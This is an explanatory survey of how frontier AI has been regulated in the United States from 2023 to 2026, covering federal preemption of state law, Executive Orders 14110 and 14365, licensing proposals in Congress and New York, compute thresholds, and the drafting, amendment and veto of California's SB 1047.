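# Oversight of frontier AI in the United States, 2023 to 2026: licensing, audits, federal preemption and the move to stricter rules

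## Who can regulate frontier AI, and with what tools

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, trained at great expense by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies. Oversight of frontier AI in the United States consists of the pledges, laws, tests and orders that public authorities use to try to limit the models' dangers, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that in early December 2026 Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI statute and states were moving ahead with their own rules. The debate has therefore been about how strict the rules should be and whether the federal government or the states should write them.

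### The states and Congress

American states hold what courts call the police power, a general authority to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Congress can act only under powers the Constitution lists, and the important one for AI is its power over interstate commerce.

State law therefore applies to AI developers even where no statute mentions AI. All fifty states prohibit deceptive or unfair business practices. State tort law, which judges have developed case by case, lets people injured by a defective product sue its maker over the product's design, manufacture or warnings. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026) describes how both bodies of law apply to food and drugs, which a large federal agency also regulates.

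Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, offers a rule of thumb for dividing regulation of a new technology between the states and the federal government. The states' case is strongest on local questions of health and safety, and the federal case is strongest on interstate commerce and national security. By that rule, frontier development falls mostly on the federal side, since one model serves customers in every state. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, reach a similar view on economic grounds. Training a model costs a great deal up front and serving one more customer costs little, so a single national rule saves more here than in an area such as AI in mortgage lending, where state regulators know the local market.

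Both works find that with earlier technologies such as air travel, the federal government and the states settled the boundary between their powers piece by piece, as the technology and the industry developed. Bullock traces the same pattern in electricity, which cities regulated first, then the states, and from 1935 partly the federal government. Neither work concludes that Congress should stop the states from regulating AI. People who want faster federal action reply that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones. Their opponents answer that states can try out rules while Congress is deadlocked.

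### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes its forms.

In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides certain state laws, and its exact wording determines how many. The Supreme Court has broadly interpreted clauses that preempt state laws "related to" a subject, but has given a narrower reading to clauses that apply only where federal rules are "covering" a subject. Many statutes forbid state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. Under that wording, a state rule can be preempted even if a company could easily obey both. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court struck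 down California rules for slaughterhouses on this ground.

Conflict preemption needs no such clause. It applies where a company cannot comply with both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The distinctions can be fine, as drug labelling cases show. The Court let a patient sue the maker of a brand-name drug for failing to warn of its risks, but it has twice thrown out similar claims against makers of generic drugs because federal labelling rules barred those companies from adding the warning. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate, as in nuclear safety.

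Outcomes in preemption cases are hard to predict. The Supreme Court sometimes presumes that Congress did not mean to override the states' police power, but it decides other cases without mentioning that presumption. Several justices have also criticized the idea that a state law can be preempted merely for obstructing a purpose that is not in the text of the federal statute.

Congress can choose how much room to leave the states:

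- **Floor preemption** sets a federal minimum and lets more protective state laws stand. The minimum wage works this way. The federal rate is $7.25 an hour, and a worker whom both federal and state law cover gets the higher of the two, according to the Department of Labor's *Minimum Wage* page.
- **Ceiling preemption** makes the federal rule the maximum as well. Nutrition labels on food are the everyday case: Congress wrote tough rules and let states enforce them but not change them, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount.
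- **A moratorium** stops states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not a federal rule takes their place. The ten-year ban that House Republicans proposed in 2025 was, in the terms of the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, an act of express preemption.
- **A savings clause** lists the kinds of state law that survive, for example laws that apply to every business and do not single out AI.

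A federal floor is easy to apply when the rule is a number, such as a minimum wage. It is much harder to tell whether a state's audit requirement protects people more than a federal testing requirement. Some federal consumer statutes have an agency decide whether a state law is inconsistent with the federal one, and forbid it to find an inconsistency if the state law gives consumers greater protection. An AI statute with a floor would need a similar provision, or judges would have to decide how to compare the requirements.

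Savings clauses are also weaker than they look. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a car safety case, the Court relied partly on a savings clause to hold that a federal statute did not expressly preempt injury claims. It then held that the same claims were preempted anyway because they conflicted with the federal scheme.

Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a Supreme Court ruling that bears on a moratorium on state AI laws without accompanying federal regulation. Under that ruling, Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate; it must also create a federal scheme that regulates private actors. That scheme need not be demanding. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 reduced federal control of fares and routes and barred states from regulating them instead. But Bullock notes that the act covered a narrow subject that governments had regulated for decades, and left most state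 aviation law in place.

### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it cannot by itself void a state statute. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 targeted state AI laws, but the law firm Reed Smith's *Practical impact of President Trump's new executive order curbing state AI laws* explains that those laws stay in force until a court blocks them or Congress preempts them. The order's text (Federal Register, 2025) illustrates what a president can do instead.

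The president can challenge state AI laws in court, and his executive order told the attorney general to create a task force solely for that purpose. To block a law, the task force must convince a judge that existing federal rules preempt it or that it violates the Constitution, for instance by regulating commerce outside the state's borders.

The president can also use federal funding to put pressure on states. The order told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, and told other agencies to see whether they could put similar conditions on their discretionary grants. The qualifier "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" matters because Congress controls spending, and an agency can set only the conditions Congress has authorized. A state can also refuse the money and keep its law.

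Finally, he can direct agencies to use powers Congress has delegated to them. A valid federal regulation can preempt state law, as a statute can. So the order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models and asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws.

It is unclear whether Congress ever gave these agencies such power over AI. Sehgal (2026), in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for Vermont legislators, found that the FCC has no clear authority over AI development and that the FTC's ban would "probably not" preempt state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that opposes the order, says the FTC cannot preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends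 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Statutes do plainly give the executive some powers, such as export controls, but these let it regulate companies and do not by themselves remove state laws.

### The tools, from light to heavy

Governments have proposed or used seven main tools to regulate frontier developers. The table gives the usual form of each tool, though the details differ from law to law.

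| Tool | Who acts | When | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The developer makes a promise to the public or the government | Whenever it chooses | Bad publicity, but no penalty for declining to sign |
| Disclosure | The developer publishes its safety policies or test results | On a schedule that the law sets, often before a release | A fine, usually after a state attorney general sues |
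| Safety incident report | The developer notifies an authority | Within a fixed time after a serious failure or misuse | A fine for a late, missing or false report |
| Independent audit | An outside body checks the developer against the law or its own commitments | At regular intervals or before a release | A fine for blocking the audit; a bad result may lead only to a published finding |
| Liability or duty of care | Injured people or an attorney general sue, and a court decides | Usually after harm | Damages, or a court order to change conduct |
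| Licence | A government body approves or rejects an activity | Before the developer trains, releases or exports a model | Going ahead is illegal |
| Stop power | An agency or court blocks or suspends a model | Before or after release, once the authority sees a danger or violation | Penalties for defying the order |

This order is approximate, because a liability rule with ruinous damages could burden a company more than a licence that an agency grants routinely. Laws also combine tools. According to Keith, a Utah bill from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

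A voluntary safety pledge can acquire some legal force, because a company that advertises a commitment and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers, which consumer law already prohibits. Disclosure laws go further by requiring companies to say what they do. They do not necessarily require companies to act more safely, and a developer could satisfy some of them by publishing a thin plan and following it.

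An audit is supposed to close that gap by having someone outside the company check. How well it does so depends on questions lawmakers had not settled as of December 2026. At the panel Keith covered, Fiefia raised the conflict of interest in letting a company pick and pay its own auditor. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, wanted lawmakers to first define what an AI audit measures and against what standard. Without a standard, two competent auditors could reach opposite results on the same model.

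The step up to licensing is the largest, and the history of drug regulation shows why. Before 1938, federal law let the government remove harmful drugs already on the market. A 1938 statute required makers of new drugs to show that the drugs were safe before selling them, and a 1962 amendment also required proof that they worked, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. This moved the burden of proof from the government to the manufacturer. It also meant that delay, which used to leave a drug on sale, now kept it off the market. A stop power leaves the burden on the government, as the pre-1938 law did. The developer may proceed until an authority finds a reason to intervene, and the authority has to find it in time.

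Supporters of licensing argue that a single regulator can build expertise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear site. Fu and Phillips-Robins agree about expertise but warn that one regulator can become a bottleneck. They note the common criticism that the commission and the Food and Drug Administration slow innovation more than safety requires. Bullock thinks drug-style licensing of frontier models is "probably a bad idea". These objections are serious for AI because developers release new models every few months. They are weaker against a stop power, which places little burden on a developer until someone uses it.

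### The compute threshold

Most American laws and bills on frontier models define the models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, which first entered federal rules with President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

A simple estimate shows what the number means. A model consists of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. That is 2 operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4. So:

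training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 10^12 (one trillion) active parameters and 2 × 10^13 (twenty trillion) tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26

This model is 20 per cent over the threshold. With 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, its estimated training compute would be 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the estimate counts only these active parameters. It also leaves out later rounds of training, so lawmakers have to specify whether those rounds count.

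A developer with 40,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need all of them for about 87 days to complete the example run. Companies plan runs of that size well in advance. The threshold appeals to lawmakers mainly because a developer knows before starting whether the rule will apply, even though nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do. Critics object that computation is a poor measure of danger. Some laws add a revenue threshold, usually 500 million dollars a year, and define a company above both thresholds as a large frontier developer.

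### What counts as hardening

Many accounts of American AI policy claim that it grew stricter after 2023. This change, called hardening, is a move from voluntary pledges and disclosure to binding duties, outside checks and the power to stop development or deployment. A law that fines companies for failing to publish a safety plan is harder than a pledge to publish the same plan, and a law that requires an outside audit is harder still.

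Failed bills are evidence of what legislators wanted, but they bind nobody. Repeals count against the claim that rules have become stricter, and so would a moratorium that removed state duties without replacing them. A power that an authority has used is stronger evidence than one it has never used. The states, Congress and the president may also have moved in different directions, so the claim needs to be checked separately for each.

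## Licensing proposals and the federal reporting order, 2023 to 2024

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked three witnesses how Congress should regulate AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to Congress to plead for regulation (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press).

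The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted Altman as proposing "licensing or registration requirements". Licensing would let the government refuse a model, whereas under registration it would only learn that the model exists. Under questioning, Altman chose licensing. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody may build a nuclear plant without a licence, and he wanted an agency that could issue and revoke AI licences. Altman agreed, and later in the hearing he put such an agency first on his list of reforms.

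Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, an approach she called "precision regulation". She would require disclosure of the training data and performance of an algorithm used in elections, for instance, and apply lighter rules to low-risk uses. She saw no need for a new agency, because existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, but she said some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed.

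Montgomery's approach works best where a company chooses how to use a model and can be held responsible for that choice. It is less useful when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a pathogen, because no regulated company chose that use. The third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before any wide release, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. He also warned that if Missouri and California had different rules, companies might have to train a separate, very expensive model for each, a problem that later dominated the preemption debate.

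### Four designs

The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing system in September 2023. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants.

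These conditions concern the developer's procedures. The senators did not specify how a model had to perform on the tests, or what an unlicensed developer would pay. The fuller text in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), part of a Georgetown University archive of AI policy documents, adds a second means of enforcement, which would let people sue if an AI system harmed them. It also calls for Congress to clarify that Section 230, which shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI.

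CSET, a Georgetown research centre, cautioned that Congress would need to define the key elements before it could properly license AI firms. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but no licensing bill followed that year. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would fine developers $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without federal evaluation, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

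New York's version was far more detailed and much broader. Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (A8195) in October 2023. It had no compute threshold. Operators of any "high-risk" system would need a licence from the state's secretary of state. The definition of "high-risk" included software that stores patient records, scores credit or profiles people for targeted advertising. Developers of autonomous weapons would need the licence before starting work.

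The secretary could refuse an applicant whose "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not command the community's confidence. That is a test of the people running the business, similar to the one New York applies to consumer lenders, and it would reveal little about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The secretary would also periodically review each system's source code and results, and each operator would need a means of shutting the system down and an outside ethics board of at least five people.

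Licensees would also need written consent before they changed how a system makes decisions or gave it new functions. Consent would be automatic if the secretary did not answer within 30 business days, or 60 with an extension. For a complete rewrite, the secretary could take 180 business days plus an extension of up to 180 days, or about fourteen months. Developers would have replaced many frontier models by then. The consent rule also covered changes to source code. But training alters a model's parameters and can leave the code untouched, so a developer could have argued that the rule did not cover a retrained model.

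Most violations carried a civil penalty of up to the violator's gain or the damage caused, whichever was greater. It was a felony to wilfully let high-risk source code spread beyond control or to knowingly operate a prohibited kind of system, such as a weapon without meaningful human control. The bill never left committee. Its last action, according to LegiScan's *Comments* page, was the Assembly's referral to the science and technology committee on 3 January 2024. Vanel filed another act with the same name and the same four parts, *New York Assembly Bill A03356* (2025).

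In April 2024 senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) proposed a much narrower licence. Their plan covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in biological or chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Blumenthal and Hawley had named GPT-4 as a model that needed a licence, but outside estimates put its training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the new threshold. Senator Reed's office said in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that the plan covered only models "still yet to be developed".

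The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (AGORA, 2024) would require a developer to notify the government before training a model and obtain a licence before releasing it. To qualify, the model would need sufficient safeguards against helping with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks. Licences would be tiered, so a low-risk model might be approved for open release, which lets anyone download it, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers. The senators specified no penalty and left open who would grant the licences, offering the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or an interagency committee as options.

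The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the plan but thought the licensing test, which would examine only four kinds of misuse, was too narrow. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) urged the senators to also cover systems that people fail to control, which could cause a catastrophe even if their users mean well.

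By December the four senators, joined by Democrat Maggie Hassan, had dropped the licence. Their *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would create a review office in the Commerce Department and work as follows:

1. The office designs an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It measures them against a baseline, which is what a person could do without access to a frontier model.
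2. The developer runs the evaluation on its own model, then sends the office the results and a written notice that it wants to deploy.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. If it finds that the developer has not sufficiently reduced a risk to national security, it may prohibit deployment. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the secretary of commerce.

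The bill made testing compulsory, but a developer that had given notice could proceed unless the office stopped it. The bill did not expressly forbid release during a review, and it left the secretary to set timelines by regulation. If the secretary set none, a developer might release a model, or even publish its parameters for anyone to copy, before the office decided.

This was the only one of the three federal designs to specify penalties. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists introduction as the only action.

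### The dispute over licensing

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made the case for strong federal oversight. They gave three reasons why after-the-fact regulation suits frontier models poorly. Dangerous capabilities can appear without the developer expecting them. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable because users keep finding ways around them. Capabilities also spread, because others can steal or copy a model, or download it if the developer publishes its parameters.

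The last point bears most directly on licensing, because a regulator cannot recall a model, as it could a defective car, once thousands of people have copied it to their own machines. If the model could cause very great harm, a fine after release would come too late to prevent it. Anderljung and colleagues still wanted government to start by developing safety standards and requiring developers to register and report, with licensing as one way to enforce the standards if self-regulation proved too weak. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went further in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, endorsing licences for general-purpose models like GPT-4 outright.

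The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. Licensing keeps a capability from dangerous people only if nearly everyone able to build it obeys, and more people become able to build it as training gets cheaper. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 6 × 10^25 next year, below the threshold in the senators' bill, and 1.5 × 10^25 two years later. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold and license more and more developers, or accept that the capability would spread.

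Supporters can partly answer this objection. Altman told the hearing that few companies could make the necessary chips and that the United States had considerable power over them, so the government could find the largest training runs. Those runs also tend to produce a dangerous capability first. A licence could therefore give people time, perhaps a few years, to secure computer networks or screen orders for synthetic DNA, though it would be justified only if they used that time. The objection is much stronger against a licence meant to keep a capability scarce permanently.

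Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that licensing would concentrate the industry. Large companies can afford lawyers and months of delay, and a flaw in one of a few approved models would reach every product built on it. Many people suspected that OpenAI favoured licensing because it would reduce competition. Supporters answer that a threshold of 10^26 operations exempts nearly every small company. That protects startups that build on other firms' models, but not companies that want to compete at the frontier, which must cross the threshold. Blumenthal and Hawley tried to address incumbents' influence by proposing strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. Such rules might keep the regulator impartial without making licensing cheaper for newcomers.

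In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence, Lindsey Gailmard and colleagues examined whether government could make disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing work. They warned that each could fail to achieve its aim or undermine another policy goal. A licensing agency needs an agreed way to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and staff who can apply it. Drug regulators have clinical trials and defined medical outcomes, but AI had no comparable tests in 2023. A strict licence would also conflict with the aim of keeping AI development open and competitive.

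This objection was strongest against the 2023 proposals, because neither Blumenthal and Hawley's conditions nor New York's character test specified what a safe model was. The December 2024 bill at least required the office to write a test and scoring rubrics, and authorized $50 million for the work. But it gave the office only one year to produce them, although researchers still disagreed about how to measure the risks. Supporters can fairly answer that regulators often develop their methods on the job, but the early decisions made that way will be unreliable.

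### Pledges and compulsory reports

The Biden administration began by obtaining promises from AI companies. At the White House in July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, to share information about risks and to protect unreleased model parameters from theft. They also promised to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations. The testing promises applied to models more powerful than those already on the market. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September. The agreement set no standard that models had to meet and carried no penalties.

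Compulsion came on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Congress had passed no licensing law, so President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute of 1950 that lets the government demand information from companies about industries important to national defence. Under the order, the Commerce Department was to require developers of the largest models to report:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from intruders;
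- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they were secured;
- the results of safety tests in which people deliberately try to make the model do harm, known as red-teaming.

The order applied these duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations until the department wrote its own definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biological models are generally much smaller than chatbots but could be more directly useful for designing a pathogen. By the earlier estimate of training compute, a model with ten billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

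Companies also had to report the location and total power of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second and very fast internal connections. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of the maximum, so they would take about 29 days. A smaller cluster can still cross the model threshold if it runs for longer, so the two rules did not always cover the same companies. The senators' bill of December 2024 would have required owners to report data centres that met the same threshold of 10^20 operations a second.

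Biden's order required developers to report test results but, unlike the licensing proposals, gave officials no authority to stop a model's release. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a novice real help in making a toxin. Under the April 2024 framework, the government could withhold a licence, which would make release illegal. Under the December 2024 bill, the developer would have had to submit the finding, and the office could then have prohibited deployment. Under Biden's order, the developer had to report the result but could release the model the next day. Officials who wanted to prevent that could try persuasion or look for some other legal power.

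The reporting order still went further than the July pledges, because it legally required companies to tell officials about the largest training runs while still planning them. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the act to compel reports. The penalty for refusing was small for firms of this size, however, since wilfully ignoring a demand for information under the act can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

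In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to notify it each quarter if they had passed either threshold or planned to do so within six months. Those companies would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about safety tests and security. Officials expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. They had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

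## California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

California came closer than Congress to passing a binding safety law for frontier models. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### How the bill changed

The March version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described it, required a developer to decide before training a covered model whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to build a biological weapon. If it could, it certified this "positive safety determination" under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most other duties. Otherwise, it could still train the model, but only with safeguards, a means of shutting the model down and further tests afterwards.

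The certificate required knowledge that developers rarely have before training. They also had to allow for capabilities that outside experts might add later. In April the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Models Act* (2024) replaced the certificate with a "limited duty exemption". At a June hearing, Wiener agreed to remove the exemption too, according to the transcript CalMatters published. From then on, every developer of a covered model had the same basic duties.

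| | March 2024 | June 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance on benchmarks | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Same, plus a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
| Safety standard | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or add safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
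| Who would oversee it | A new Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
| Outside audit | Division to set up accreditation | From 2028 | Every year from 2026 |

The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three groups that sponsored the bill. The amendments moved the division's main tasks, such as updating the compute threshold and regulating auditors, to the state's Government Operations Agency. Companies would now send a signed statement of compliance to the attorney general.

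The new "reasonable care" standard came from ordinary injury law. It concerns how a developer behaves, so a company that took sensible precautions might avoid liability even if its model caused a disaster. The amendments also limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Some experts thought these changes weakened the bill, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*. But other amendments made it stricter. Developers would have to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only sending them to the division. Auditors who lied in a report could face penalties.

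Many of the August changes followed requests from Anthropic. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The company objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state sues over an inadequate safety plan before anyone has been hurt. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and applying it to one product launch had still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic proposed that each developer write and publish its own plan and be truthful about following it. If a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the plan's quality when deciding liability.

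Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Anthropic had asked him to abolish the division, remove references to perjury and drop a rule on uniform pricing, and he did all three. He did not extend the deadline for developers to report incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, or remove the rule that cloud companies identify large customers.

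On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it had wanted. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It still worried about the audits and about court orders before any harm had occurred, yet those were among the few provisions that could have prevented a catastrophe directly. Liability deters companies through the threat of damages, and that threat is limited because no company can pay more than it owns.

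### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

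SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered comparable harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime, as well as other harms of similar severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

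A developer had duties at several stages:

- **Before training**, it had to protect the model from intruders, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests it would run and the conditions for a shutdown.
- **Before release**, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
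- **Each year**, it had to review its protocol, hire an outside auditor and send the attorney general a statement of compliance.
- **After a safety incident**, such as the theft of a model's parameters, it had 72 hours to report to the attorney general.

SB 1047 would have barred companies from punishing employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. This protection would have applied even if the company had broken no law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

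The bill would have let the attorney general sue for damages, a court order or a civil penalty. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. If a developer skipped its audit and nobody was in danger, the attorney general could not have sought that penalty but could have asked a judge to order the audit.

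SB 1047 combined disclosure, audits and liability with a power for courts to block a model's release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) insisted that the bill did not create a licensing system. No official had to approve a model, and the developer first judged whether the model's risk was unreasonable, though that judgement was open to challenge.

### Who would answer for a fine-tuned model

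Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, worried that they would be liable for what strangers did with the models. Suppose Company A trains and releases such a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. By the estimate in the first section, training takes about 83 million hours of chip time, which costs $150 million at $1.80 an hour. Company B then fine-tunes its own copy, also paying $1.80 an hour.

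| B's fine-tuning run | Cost | Is B a developer under the bill? | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | $1.25 million | No | A, for the model it released |
| 2 × 10^25 operations | $25 million | No | A, including for risks from B's version |
| 4 × 10^25 operations | $50 million | Yes | B for its new model; A for the original |

Suppose B makes the cheapest of these runs and removes the model's refusals to help with attacks. A criminal then uses B's version to cause $600 million of damage to the power grid. The attorney general could sue A, but would have to show that A had not taken reasonable care and that its release had "materially enabled" the attack. A might reply that the instructions the criminal used were easy to find elsewhere. If A lost, it would face a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation, and possibly damages. B would have no duties under SB 1047,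 although its victims could still sue it under ordinary tort law.

The final text counted fine-tuned copies as "covered model derivatives" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so B's cheap version fell outside the definition. This was probably a drafting mistake, since Calvin described the $10 million line as a protection for people who fine-tune models. A could still have been liable on the ground that its original model had enabled the attack, but its lawyers could have used this exclusion to argue otherwise.

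The Assembly committee had already noticed a deeper problem in June. Responsibility would pass to the company doing the fine-tuning only after it had used 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a new covered model. Yet OpenAI had reported that its models began to change their behaviour after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model with a trillion active parameters:

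6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^5 = 1.2 × 10^18 operations

That is one hundred-millionth of the computing power used in A's original training run, and it would cost about $1.50. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee its model's safety against so much possible retraining.

Anthropic's argument for holding developers responsible is weakest for open models. In its July letter, Anthropic pointed out that courts would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse to help. But if anyone can cheaply undo that training, the developer of an open model has to consider how dangerous the model would be without it. If the model would be dangerous enough, reasonable care might mean not publishing its parameters.

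Open-source developers commonly objected that they could not shut down copies of their models on other people's computers. The bill met this objection by requiring a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described a June amendment that clarified this point.

### Supporters and opponents

Wiener said the bill was meant to write into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and other leaders, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*. The Assembly committee quoted an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

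Wiener's description understated the change. Under the White House pledges, a company that released a risky model faced bad publicity, while SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether the company's precautions were reasonable. But opponents who described liability as wholly new were exaggerating, because California law already made people liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care.

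Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told Wiener that the bill would discourage investment and weaken America's lead in AI. OpenAI also opposed the bill and wanted the federal government to set the rules. Elon Musk supported the bill, while Representative Nancy Pelosi criticized it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" after the August amendments.

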